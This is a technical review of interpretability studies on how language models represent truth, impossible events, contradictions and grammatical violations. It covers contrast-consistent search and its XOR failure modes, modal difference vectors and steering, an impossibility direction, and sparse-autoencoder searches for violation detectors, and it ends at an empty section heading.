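Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When a prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS on its activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

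CCS was less accurate than a newer method that also needs no labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that CCS reached 67.0% accuracy on mathematics problems, compared with 77.0% for the newer method. The figures were 63.0% and 90.9% on questions that invite common misconceptions, and 53.0% and 68.0% on comparisons of chatbot replies. The CCS figures use the best layer and the better of the two possible labellings, and choosing the better labelling alone guarantees at least 50%.

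### Why the rule does not single out truth

The rule that two opposite texts should receive opposite values applies to any yes-or-no property, as *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) points out. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) go further in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proving that any way of dividing the questions into two groups, however arbitrary, corresponds to a probe with the lowest possible loss.

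In Farquhar and colleagues' main example, both texts in a pair contain the same film review, but one ends by calling its sentiment "positive" and the other "negative". They then added a random word to the end of both texts, "Banana" for half the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. Let s be 1 for "Shed" and 0 for "Banana", and let d be 1 for the text that says "negative" and 0 for the text that says "positive". The table shows a probe that computes s⊕d.

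| Added word | p⁺ (text says "positive") | p⁻ (text says "negative") | Loss | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two values in each pair add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so the loss is zero. The final answer depends only on whether the text ends in "Shed". A probe that detected "Shed" directly would fail, since it would give both texts in a pair the same value.

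Truth has the same form in this dataset. If r is 1 when the review really is positive, the statement about its sentiment is true when r⊕d is 1. The loss is the same for r⊕d and s⊕d because it depends only on how the probe's values change between the two texts of a pair. For the same reason, reversing both of a CCS probe's values on any set of questions leaves the loss unchanged if the loss treats high and low probabilities symmetrically, as Farquhar and colleagues prove.

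Subtracting the averages does not help either. s⊕d equals s in texts that say "positive" and the reverse of s in texts that say "negative". Either way it is 1 in half of the texts, so s⊕d has the same average in both groups. Subtracting the averages therefore removes a direction for "negative" but leaves one for s⊕d.

The proof shows that such probes exist, but a linear probe can only compute s⊕d if it is linearly readable from the model's activations. Farquhar and colleagues therefore trained probes on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. They ran CCS 50 times with different random starting weights. When they added the random words, accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%, and a substantial share of the CCS probes predicted "Banana" or "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

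In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert on reviews and gave her opinion of each one, which was chosen at random. CCS then mostly learned Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Even when her opinion was implicit, with the prompt describing only her general view of texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes learned to predict it on those texts.

Two simpler methods failed in the same way. One finds the main axis of the differences between paired activations, and the other finds the main clusters. The first was 97–98% as effective as CCS on Burns and colleagues' original data. CCS may therefore find whichever difference between paired texts is most prominent, which is truth in favourable datasets, and the logical rule may contribute little.

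### Do models represent XORs of arbitrary features?

The results for these simpler methods also suggest that Chinchilla represents an XOR. If the model only added a vector for "Shed", that vector would be in both texts of a pair and would cancel in their difference. A vector for s⊕d is in only one of the two texts, so it remains in the difference, and the sign of the difference reveals the word.

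One of Farquhar's co-authors explained the result in this way and guessed that models commonly compute XORs of their features. In 2024, a sceptical researcher formulated and tested a stronger version of this idea. In the strong form, whenever a model linearly represents a and b, it also linearly represents a⊕b, even if a⊕b is of no use to the model. In the weak form, this happens for many pairs of features, but not necessarily all. In both forms, "represents" means only that the feature can be read from the model's activations.

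The strong form implies that probes should almost never work on new kinds of text, yet they often do. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for a on texts in which b is never present. In those texts a⊕b always equals a, so the probe should rely equally on the directions for a and a⊕b if they are equally prominent. In texts where b is present, a⊕b is the reverse of a, so the two contributions cancel and the probe does no better than chance. The same problem should arise for each of the many features that a model represents but that don't vary in the training texts.

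The researcher tested LLaMA-2-13B on city statements and their negations from Marks and Tegmark, 1,500 of each. Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", for example "Alice: The city of Turin is not in Italy." The researcher trained logistic regression probes on layer 14 activations at the final full stop, using 80% of the statements, and tested them on the rest.

The probes recovered whether a statement began with "Alice", whether it contained "not" and whether it was true. They also recovered the XORs of these features, including "Alice" XOR "not", which has no obvious use. Accuracy was perfect or nearly perfect in every case the researcher examined. The result was the same when the names came at the end, and for randomly generated text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". When the researcher subtracted each group's average from the representations of the affirmative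 and negated statements, a probe could no longer detect "not" but could still read its XORs with the other two features.

The strong form has not held up in tests on other models. In a preliminary attempt on one, probes were over 90% accurate at detecting an "Alice" prefix and the sentiment of a product review, but at most 75% accurate on the XOR of the two, an accuracy that a probe for "or" can match. In another test, on Pythia-70M, a model almost 200 times smaller than LLaMA-2-13B, accuracy exceeded 75% only in the last layer at one stage of training. The strong form would also require models to represent XORs of XORs, which would take more directions than any model has room for.

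### By-product or useful computation

A model may compute many combinations, such as "Alice" XOR "not", in its early layers because later layers might use them. Combining other features with "not" is often useful. For example, the truth-times-polarity term in Bürger and colleagues' equation is an XOR of truth and negation. It is harder to think of a use for the XOR of unrelated features such as "true" and "banana".

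Alternatively, XORs may be a by-product of other computations. In the simplest version of this idea, any large nonlinear network mixes its inputs so thoroughly that XORs become readable by chance. To test this, the researcher shuffled the numbers within each of LLaMA's weight matrices, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps the overall statistics of its weights. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but their accuracy on the XOR did not exceed the 75% baseline, so random mixing in a network of this kind is not enough to make XORs readable.

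XOR can also become readable as a by-product when learned features interfere with one another. Suppose feature a normally adds the vector u to the activation and feature b adds v, but when both are present the activation also shifts by 0.1 along a third direction, perhaps because the same attention heads carry both features and have to divide their attention. The coordinate along that direction is then 0.1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, so a probe can compute XOR as a + b minus 20 times this coordinate. This works perfectly as long as the activations contain very little noise, even though the model never computed XOR for any purpose.

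In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) found a related by-product in a small trained network. The network had 100 on-or-off inputs, three of them on at a time, and a single layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons. It had to make "both are on" linearly readable for all 4,950 pairs of inputs, too many for each pair to have its own neuron. Each neuron gave every input one of two weights, typically about 0.1 or −0.25. For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four groups: those that give the positive weight to both inputs (A), only the first (B₁), only the second (B₂) or neither (C). The table shows each group's approximate outputs, leaving out the effect of the other inputs.

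| Inputs that are on | A | B₁ | B₂ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The combination 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂) equals 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. The same neurons also give XOR, as 6.67(B₁ + B₂ − 2C), although Newgas never trained the network to compute it. The four columns are linearly independent, so any other function of the two inputs is also a linear combination of them.

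However, the largest weight in the formula for XOR is 13.3, compared with 4 in the formula for "both". Reading a single input also needs no weight above 4. The other inputs add noise to every neuron, and larger weights amplify that noise. Probes are usually trained with a penalty on large weights, so a probe that can use either a or a⊕b will mostly use a.

This helps explain why probes can work on new kinds of text. Suppose the activations vary by ±2 along the direction for a and by ±1 along the direction for a⊕b, and a probe's weights are proportional to these amounts. In training, where a and a⊕b agree, the probe's score is ±(2 × 2 + 1 × 1) = ±5. When b is present, they disagree and the score is ±(4 − 1) = ±3, which still has the correct sign.

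The results from LLaMA are consistent with this. In the 2024 tests, "Alice" and "not" were visible among the three axes along which the activations varied most, while their XOR appeared only from about the sixth axis on. A truth probe trained on the "Alice" statements worked on the "Bob" statements. Transfer from affirmative to negated statements was much worse, as expected if the XOR of truth and "not" is unusually prominent.

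Newgas's network is far simpler than a language model, and its solution depends on few inputs being on together. With ten or more on at once, training began to produce cruder solutions, especially in networks with no more neurons than inputs. One of these just added the two inputs, so XOR could not be read from the result. The by-product explanation is still more plausible for pairs such as "Alice" and "not", because it doesn't require their XORs to serve a purpose and it predicts that those XORs will be faint. None of these experiments changed an activation along an XOR direction, so there is no evidence that the models use such XORs.

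### Truth probes on compound statements

If a truth direction represents the truth of whole sentences, it should also work for sentences joined by "and" or "or". In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this with simple statements on six topics, including animals, cities and chemical symbols. They trained three kinds of linear probe and one small neural network probe on one layer of each of eight Llama models. They counted a probe as successful on a topic if its AUROC was above the chance level of 0.5.

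For negation, they trained on affirmative statements and tested on the negated versions.

| Models | Topics with AUROC above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-tuned | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently, and that earlier failures on negated statements were due to the models rather than the probes. Layer choice may also matter, as it did for Poulis and colleagues, so a weaker model might pass at a layer Bao and colleagues did not test.

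Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative and negated simple statements, then tested them on compound statements that joined two affirmative statements from the same topic with "and" or "or". In Llama-3.1-8B, all four kinds of probe succeeded on every topic for both "and" and "or". The probes did better with "and" on animals, chemical symbols and Spanish words, which the researchers take as a hint that "or" is harder for the model to interpret.

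An AUROC above 0.5 is a very weak criterion for success. As a control, Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained the probes on statements about animals. The AUROCs on held-out statements were 0.50, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four with the trained weights. Two of the four probes on the randomized model would therefore have counted as successes. The threshold also counts both an AUROC of 0.48, which is almost no signal, and one near 0, which is a strong signal reversed, as failures.

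Even useful probes can make many mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B answered 55.3% of trivia questions correctly. One of the truth probes accepted 80.3% of its answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. The accepted answers were more accurate than the full set, but the probe still accepted nearly two thirds of the wrong answers.

AUROC measures only how a probe ranks statements, regardless of the threshold, so a high AUROC would not show that the probe responds to "and" or "or" either. Suppose two statements are independent and each is true half the time. The table shows the AUROC of two simple scores that do not depend on the connecting word.

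| Score | "and" | "or" | "exactly one" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of the second statement only | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Number of true statements | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Counting the true statements ranks both kinds of compound perfectly, because "and" and "or" use the same weighted sum with different thresholds. A model could therefore pass this test by adding up the truth of the parts, without combining them according to the connecting word. Comparing "Paris is in France and Rome is in Japan" with "Paris is in France or Rome is in Japan" would show which it does. Each sentence contains one true statement, so a count would score them the same. Only the second sentence is true, so a direction for the truth of whole sentences should place them on opposite sides of one threshold.

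## Impossible events and contradictions

In a sentence that describes an impossible event, each word usually makes sense on its own, but the combination makes the event impossible. Language models have directions that separate impossible events from merely unusual ones, often more reliably than the probabilities the models assign to the sentences. There is less evidence that these directions form one general representation of impossibility, or that models use them consistently.

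### Improbable, impossible and inconceivable

*Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides events into four modal categories: probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable. Its examples are ways of chilling a drink. Chilling a drink with ice is probable because people usually do it that way. Chilling it with snow is improbable, meaning possible but uncommon. Chilling it with fire is impossible because it violates a law of nature, though one can imagine a world in which fire is cold. Chilling it with yesterday is inconceivable because a day isn't the kind of thing that can chill a drink, whatever the laws of nature are.

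People distinguish impossible events from inconceivable ones, but not by how likely they seem. In psychological experiments, participants readily sorted the two kinds into different categories, but gave both likelihood ratings near zero, with no clear difference between them.

People also recognise degrees of impossibility. For example, they tend to think a spell to conjure a frog out of nothing would be harder than one to teleport a frog. A direction could in principle represent these degrees.

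### Sentence probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If the model has learned what can happen, we might expect it to assign lower probabilities to impossible sentences than to possible ones.

*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 35 base models give possible sentences a higher probability than impossible ones. It used 154 pairs of English sentences for each comparison and 57 pairs in Mandarin, with the sentences in a pair differing in one word. The models usually gave a higher probability to a doctor discovering the cure for a disease than to a stamp discovering it. They were correct less often when the stamp was replaced with "the medication", which is also impossible but is related to the topic.

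Each of the hardest pairs had an impossible sentence containing a related word and a possible sentence containing an unrelated word. For example, a brake cannot give a car a parking ticket, but an explorer could. On these pairs, every model performed at or below chance, and smaller models often did better than larger ones. Sentence probabilities partly measure whether words belong to the same topic, so "brake" gets a higher probability in a sentence about a car.

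In all these impossible sentences, a lifeless thing has a role that only a living being can fill. Lepori and colleagues classify such sentences as inconceivable rather than impossible. The models therefore failed on a distinction that should be easier than the one between snow and fire.

A low probability also doesn't show what is wrong with a sentence, which may describe an impossible event, have bad grammar or be about an unusual topic. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025) found that models gave sentences with odd meanings even lower probabilities than ungrammatical ones.

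### Building a modal difference vector

Lepori and colleagues instead looked for the categories in the models' activations. For each pair of categories, such as probable and impossible, they constructed a modal difference vector.

1. They took pairs of sentences that differ in category but in little else, such as baking a cake inside an oven and inside a freezer. The sentences came from the experiments on people. Sentences from all four categories are estimated to be about equally frequent in ordinary text, so frequency alone should not separate them.
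2. They ran the model on each sentence separately and recorded the activation at the final full stop.
3. They subtracted the activation for one sentence from that for the other, and averaged these differences over all pairs.
4. They chose the layer by cross-validation, repeatedly computing the vector from four fifths of the pairs and testing it on the rest. They then recomputed the vector at the best layer from all the pairs.
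5. To classify a new pair, they calculated the dot product of each activation with the vector. The sentence with the larger product was assigned to the category from which they had subtracted the other.

Suppose a model has the activations (5, 2) for the oven and (2, 1) for the freezer, a difference of (3, 1). For chilling a drink, it has (4, 6) for ice and (3, 3) for fire, a difference of (1, 3). The average difference is (2, 2). If "Someone cleaned a car" produces (1, 5) and "Someone cleaned a cloud" produces (3, 1), their dot products with the average difference are 12 and 8, so the method correctly selects the car as the probable case.

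This test is easier than classifying one sentence at a time because it needs no cutoff score below which a sentence counts as impossible. Such a cutoff could misclassify sentences, since an impossible sentence might score 8 while an ordinary sentence on another topic scores 7.

### Tests on new kinds of sentence

The study covered 11 models: GPT-2 in four sizes, Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters, OLMo 2 with 1, 7 and 13 billion, and Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion. Lepori and colleagues built the vectors from impossible events that break physical laws and inconceivable events that put an abstract thing in a concrete role, such as baking a cake inside a sigh. They then tested the vectors on three datasets with other kinds of violations.

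| Categories included | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probable, improbable, impossible | Violations outside physics, such as in biology | Being born with two wings |
| Probable, improbable, inconceivable | Lifeless agents, some with misleadingly related words | A microscope funding scientific research |
| Probable, improbable, inconceivable | The same words in a different order | A laptop buying a teacher |

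They compared the vectors with sentence probabilities, random directions, and the three axes along which activations varied most on Wikipedia text. For models with at least 2 billion parameters, the modal difference vectors matched or outperformed sentence probabilities on every pair of categories in the new datasets, sometimes by a wide margin.

The vectors also worked on both kinds of sentence designed to mislead a model, those with reordered words and those with related words. Sentence probabilities worked on the reordered sentences but were systematically wrong on those with related words. For example, a microscope funding research received a higher probability than a traveller funding it. The main axes of variation worked only on the sentences with related words.

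These results provide no evidence that the distinction between fire and yesterday transfers, because none of the three datasets contains both impossible and inconceivable events. Only one of the datasets provides evidence that the distinction between snow and fire transfers.

Results were mixed for models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Their vectors transferred less well, and sentence probabilities separated probable from inconceivable events better than the vectors did. Lepori and colleagues conclude that no single direction in these models reliably covers both abstract things in concrete roles and lifeless things in living roles. Size may not fully explain the gap, since four of the six smaller models are versions of GPT-2, which dates from 2019 and had much less training than recent models.

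Lepori and colleagues found that the distinctions emerged in a consistent order across models of increasing size, successive layers, and successive stages in the training of OLMo-2-7B. Inconceivable events separated from the others first, then probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. Young children also struggle to tell improbable events from impossible ones.

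### Agreement with human judgments

Lepori and colleagues tested whether the vectors reflect people's disagreement about whether an event is possible. They projected each sentence onto three vectors: probable–improbable, improbable–impossible and impossible–inconceivable. They then used the three projections in a logistic regression to predict what share of people would choose each category, holding out each sentence in turn.

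The table shows some predictions from Gemma-2-9B for events that someone is "about to" do. Each number is the estimated or actual share of people who consider the event possible.

| Event | People | Predicted from vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean a car | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Clean a road | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Clean a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Stay awake for 5 hours | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
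| Stay awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Stay awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The vectors fitted the human judgments better than the alternatives across the datasets, and better predicted which sentences people would disagree about. They had an advantage over sentence probability because they gave the regression three numbers per sentence instead of one. But random directions and the main axes of variation also gave it three numbers, and they did worse than the vectors.

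This is stronger evidence than the pairwise comparison because the regression evaluates each sentence on its own. The activations therefore contain information about how far an event is from being possible, as well as which of two events is more plausible.

### One direction or several

Four categories form six pairs, but the six vectors are not independent. If P, I and M are the average activations for probable, improbable and impossible sentences on the same topics at the same layer, then

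(P − I) + (I − M) = P − M.

The probable–impossible vector is therefore the sum of two others. The same holds for the remaining pairs, so the six vectors at one layer contain at most three independent directions.

The order in which the distinctions emerged is not evidence against a single scale, because a single scale would produce the same order if wider gaps are easier to learn. With only one direction, all four categories would lie on a line. For example, probable events could lie at 0, improbable ones at 1.2, impossible ones at 2 and inconceivable ones at 5. The model would first learn to separate inconceivable events from the rest, which are at least 3 away. It would then separate probable events from impossible ones (a gap of 2), probable from improbable (1.2), and finally improbable from impossible (0.8).

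However, such a scale would not give the model a direction for impossibility as a separate category. A threshold of 1.6 would separate impossible events at 2 from improbable ones at 1.2, but inconceivable events at 5 would also fall above it. A linear probe can select the impossible events alone if they do not lie on a line between two other categories.

Suppose instead that the model has two coordinates, one for how unlikely an event is and one for how hard it is to imagine.

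| Category | Unlikely | Hard to imagine | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Improbable | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Impossible | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Inconceivable | 2 | 3 | −1 |

Subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives impossible events the highest score, so a threshold of 1.5 separates them from the other events. This arrangement also matches the human ratings, in which people judged impossible and inconceivable events equally unlikely.

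Lepori and colleagues' correlations with human ratings suggest that the three vectors span more than one dimension, because parallel vectors at one layer would all have had the same correlations. Projections onto the probable–improbable vector closely follow how likely people think an event is, and correlate more weakly with other ratings. Projections onto the impossible–inconceivable vector instead follow how easily people can picture a sentence and how much it makes them think of physical objects or places. Projections onto the improbable–impossible vector correlate with a mixture of likelihood, ease of imagining, grammaticality and whether the sentence makes sense.

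The impossible–inconceivable vector may partly detect abstract nouns, because the inconceivable sentences used to build the vectors contain abstract words such as "sigh". This could also explain the link with imagination. Testing the vector on sentences with a concrete but lifeless agent, such as a laptop that buys a teacher, would help separate the two explanations.

Lepori and colleagues also removed each vector from the regression in turn. On the dataset with all four categories, removing any of the three made the predictions worse. On the two datasets where people made only yes-or-no judgments, removing a vector made no significant difference. The four-category result also suggests that there are several directions, though less strongly, because the vectors may come from different layers and even two noisy measurements of the same quantity can predict better than one.

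### Steering towards impossible events

Lepori and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect what models write by steering Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B as the models completed 30 sentence openings. At every token position, they added five times the vector from probable events to improbable, impossible or inconceivable ones. The table shows some of Gemma's completions of "Someone fed the child with a".

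| Steering | Completions |
|---|---|
| None | spoon, bottle of milk, syringe |
| Improbable | spoon, bowl of soup, pizza |
| Impossible | new song, video game, snake |
| Inconceivable | smile, good thing, team |

Steering worked less well in other examples. When steered towards the impossible, Gemma generated text about measuring furniture with a laser or a camera. Llama, when steered towards the inconceivable, generated text about hitting the ball with a hammer, a bat or a club.

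Lepori and colleagues then measured how unlikely the first five tokens of each completion were under the unsteered model. The tokens generally became more unlikely from no steering to steering with the improbable, impossible and inconceivable vectors, in that order. However, this measure uses the same token probabilities that can fail to distinguish possible from impossible events. Any disturbance that made the text less coherent could also make its tokens more unlikely, and Wieciech and colleagues found that adding random directions mainly damages a model's predictions. The three vectors may also differ in length, so multiplying each by five could disturb the model by different amounts.

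Lepori and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. A stronger test would include steering with random vectors of the same length and have people classify the completed events without knowing which vector was used.

### Impossible calculations

A general direction for impossibility should apply beyond events. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, looked for such a direction in prompts about mathematics and Python code. Some prompts have no valid answer under the formal rules. For example, cot(−540°) is undefined, and checking whether the number 1 starts with "1" causes an error in Python because only text has that operation. They used matched prompts with valid answers as controls.

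Du and Hu again used a difference between two averages, but first removed the 100 axes along which activations for answerable prompts varied most, to reduce the influence of topic and format. Across 11 instruction-tuned models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, the resulting direction separated answerable from impossible prompts with an average AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.907 without the removal. It was far worse at separating hard from easy answerable problems (AUROC 0.61), so it does not simply measure difficulty.

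Models often gave ordinary answers to impossible prompts. The four models that Du and Hu studied most closely acknowledged the problem in 31% to 58% of these prompts, depending on the model and subject. Du and Hu used steering to test whether the direction affects this behaviour. If it does, adding it to answerable prompts should make a model object to them, and subtracting it from impossible prompts should make the model answer some that it would otherwise object to.

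The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often behaviour changed in the expected way than it did with a random direction. Each figure is the best result from four steering strengths.

| Model | Maths, objects | Maths, answers | Code, objects | Code, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33 | 38 | 35 | 44 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 17 | 48 | 35 | 40 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 21 | 37 | 52 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 | 42 | 22 | 24 |

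The direction influences behaviour in all four models, though its effect on mathematics in Qwen3-14B is weak. Strong steering often made the models produce gibberish, which Du and Hu counted as a failure to change the behaviour. Language models helped label the responses, and the researchers checked only some of the labels by hand.

Du and Hu argue that models detect when a task is impossible but do not reliably act on it. The impossibility direction had a cosine of only 0.087 with a direction that earlier research found to control chat models' refusals of harmful requests. For six of the eight model-subject combinations used for steering, Du and Hu also measured a direction that separates the impossible prompts the model objects to from those it answers. Its cosine with the impossibility direction averaged 0.40, so recognising that a task is impossible and saying so seem to be related but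 distinct.

Results on whether one direction works across subjects are mixed. Using the mathematics direction on code, or the reverse, lowered AUROC by 0.08 on average and by as much as 0.21. Du and Hu take this as evidence against a single general direction for unanswerable questions. But if the average AUROC starts near 0.94, the average drop leaves it at about 0.86, which suggests that the two subjects share much of the signal. The scoring may exaggerate this overlap because it ignores sign, so a direction that consistently ranked impossible prompts on the wrong side would also score high.

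Transfer to other unanswerable questions varied more. In a separate test on eight models, the mathematics direction had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.98 on unanswerable school mathematics problems and 0.59 to 0.90 on questions with false premises, such as why carbon dioxide is made of oxygen. None of these tests included impossible events. Applying the mathematics direction to sentences about cleaning clouds would show whether a model treats an undefined cotangent and a physical impossibility similarly.

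### Contradictions and paradoxes

A contradiction is impossible because of logic rather than the laws of nature. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) examined how Gemma 3 4B processes contradictions and paradoxes. The study used 17 familiar cases from philosophy and logic, such as a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle, and the sentence "This sentence is false". Each case also had three rewordings and one coherent control on the same topic, such as "A square is drawn inside a circle", for a total of 85 prompts.

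Gemma had to label each statement as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. The last label covers open conceptual questions, such as whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks are replaced. Gemma chose the expected label for 47 of the 85 prompts (55.3%).

| Expected label | Prompts | Labelled as paradox |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent | 17 | 8 |
| Contradiction | 24 | 12 |
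| Paradox | 32 | 31 |
| Underdetermined | 12 | 7 |

Gemma labeled 58 of the prompts as paradoxes, including nearly half of the coherent ones. Combining the three labels other than "coherent" into "noncoherent" raises its accuracy to 82.4%, but always answering "noncoherent" would give 80%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two classes, was 0.67, compared with 0.5 for always answering "noncoherent".

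Lee then trained a linear probe at each layer to separate coherent from noncoherent statements, using the activation just before the model began its answer. Lee kept all five versions of a case together in either the training data or the test data, so the probe could not succeed by memorising individual cases. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.50 before the first layer to 0.69 at layer 12 and a peak of 0.79 at layer 18. Classifiers that used only the number of tokens, the words, or short sequences of letters scored between 0.49 and 0.54.

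Coherence is therefore easier to read from the activations than from Gemma's answers, though 0.79 is probably somewhat too high because it is the best of 35 results. A permutation test, which repeated the analysis with shuffled labels, indicated that the result was unlikely to be due to chance, even after correction for the number of layers.

The probe could be detecting something other than coherence, such as whether a statement resembles a famous puzzle, because every coherent statement is a control and every original or reworded statement is noncoherent. The model has probably seen far more discussions of "This sentence is false" than of its control, "The previous sentence is false". Lee acknowledges this confound, which the tests based on words and length reduce but cannot remove.

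Another probe predicted whether Gemma would call a statement coherent, and its balanced accuracy peaked at 0.92 at layer 17. This estimate is unstable because Gemma used the label "coherent" only 12 times. Lee also used a sparse autoencoder to look for features specific to each label. One feature was active only on paradoxes, but on just 9% of them, or about three prompts. Lee did not intervene on any of these directions or features, so the study does not show that Gemma uses them.

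Lee concludes only that the activations contain information about coherence, and explicitly declines to claim that Gemma represents impossibility. None of the four labels is specifically for ordinary falsehoods. "Paris is in Japan" is false but describes a consistent situation, so it would count as coherent, whereas a square circle cannot exist. Testing the probe on ordinary falsehoods would show whether it classifies them the same way as contradictions.

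## Broken rules of grammar and forbidden ingredients

Text can describe something ordinary and still break a constraint. "The cats licked itself" breaks a rule of English grammar, and a recipe with garlic breaks a rule if the model writing it was trained to avoid garlic. Two studies from 2026 looked for signs of such constraints inside language models and found little. One found almost no features that specifically detect ungrammatical sentences. In the other, a model's activations only slightly improved predictions of which ingredients it would leave out.

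### Searching for violation detectors

Language models usually give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical version of it. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (Hardy and Padó, 2026) examines whether models do this with detectors, features that activate when a sentence breaks a rule and that lower its probability.

They used minimal pairs, which are nearly identical sentences where only one is grammatical, such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". The pairs come from *BLiMP* (2019), a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 pairs. The two sentences have to say almost the same thing because a sentence's probability depends on its message as well as its grammar. For example, *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) points out that GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical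 "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people mostly write about a single moon.

Hardy and Padó tested six models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They used existing sparse autoencoders to search four layers of each model.

1. For every feature, they subtracted its strength on the grammatical sentence from its strength on the ungrammatical one, and averaged the result over all tokens and pairs. The features with the highest averages became the candidates.
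2. They set all the candidates to zero and measured how the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the sentence's probability) changed for both sentences.
3. They did the same with an equal number of randomly chosen features.

If the candidates are detectors, three things should be true at the same layer:

- **Effect:** removing them raises the log-likelihood of ungrammatical sentences, and does so more than removing random features.
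- **Stability:** removing them changes the log-likelihood of grammatical sentences by less than 0.05 on average, which is about 5% in probability, and by no more than chance would explain compared with random features.
- **Preference:** removing them affects ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones, again compared with random features.

The table shows how many of 13 grammatical phenomena, such as subject–verb agreement, passed each criterion in at least one layer. The number in brackets is how many of those also passed the study's significance test.

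| Model | Effect | Stability | Preference | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 11 (9) | 6 (6) | 10 (5) | 2 (1) |
| Gemma-3-270M | 13 (13) | 4 (0) | 1 (1) | 0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 13 (13) | 2 (1) | 1 (1) | 0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8 (8) | 4 (4) | 1 (1) | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 10 (10) | 1 (0) | 8 (4) | 1 (0) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 (6) | 2 (1) | 9 (3) | 1 (0) |

Of the 78 combinations of model and phenomenon, 61 passed the effect criterion, but only 4 passed all three criteria, and only 1 of those was significant. That result is doubtful because no phenomenon passed all three in a separate breakdown of GPT-2's results, which chose the layers by a different rule. Hardy and Padó also found no feature shared by all the phenomena.

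Stability was a problem throughout because the candidates also influence grammatical sentences. This remained largely true when Hardy and Padó removed only the single best candidate. They conclude that the models' information about violations is entangled with more general information about the sentence.

### What the criteria can miss

The formula for the preference criterion is stricter than its description suggests. It compares the log-likelihoods of the two sentences after the ablation, not the changes the ablation causes, so the criterion is met only if the ablated model assigns a higher log-likelihood to the ungrammatical sentences on average.

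In GPT-2, removing the candidates raised the log-likelihood of sentences with errors such as "those chair" by 0.19 and that of their grammatical partners by 0.05. The grammatical sentences were still ahead by 0.52, so this phenomenon failed the preference criterion, which 8 of the 13 phenomena pass. In 12 of the 13, the ablation changed the log-likelihoods in favour of the ungrammatical sentences, each time by more than the random ablation did. Some of these differences are tiny, and all 13 phenomena fail on stability.

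Timing is another difficulty. These models process text from left to right, so a model computes the probability of "itself" from "The cats licked" alone. A feature that becomes active on the wrong word can only affect the probabilities of later words, and here only the full stop is left. Yet the search can only find features that differ at the wrong word or after it, because the two sentences produce identical activations before it. The search could easily miss whatever made "itself" improbable.

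The rule may therefore be reflected only in a model's next-word probabilities. If the model gives "themselves" a much higher probability than "itself" after "The cats licked", it avoids the error without needing a feature that represents errors.

Hardy and Padó suggest three other reasons why they may have missed a real detector. Their score may select the wrong features, the autoencoders may have merged the detector with other features, or the information may be spread over several layers. The choice of autoencoder can also affect the result. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) found that the damage from removing a feature depends on the family of autoencoders it comes from, and that in one family, other features in the same layer often compensate for the removal.

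### Readable without a dedicated feature

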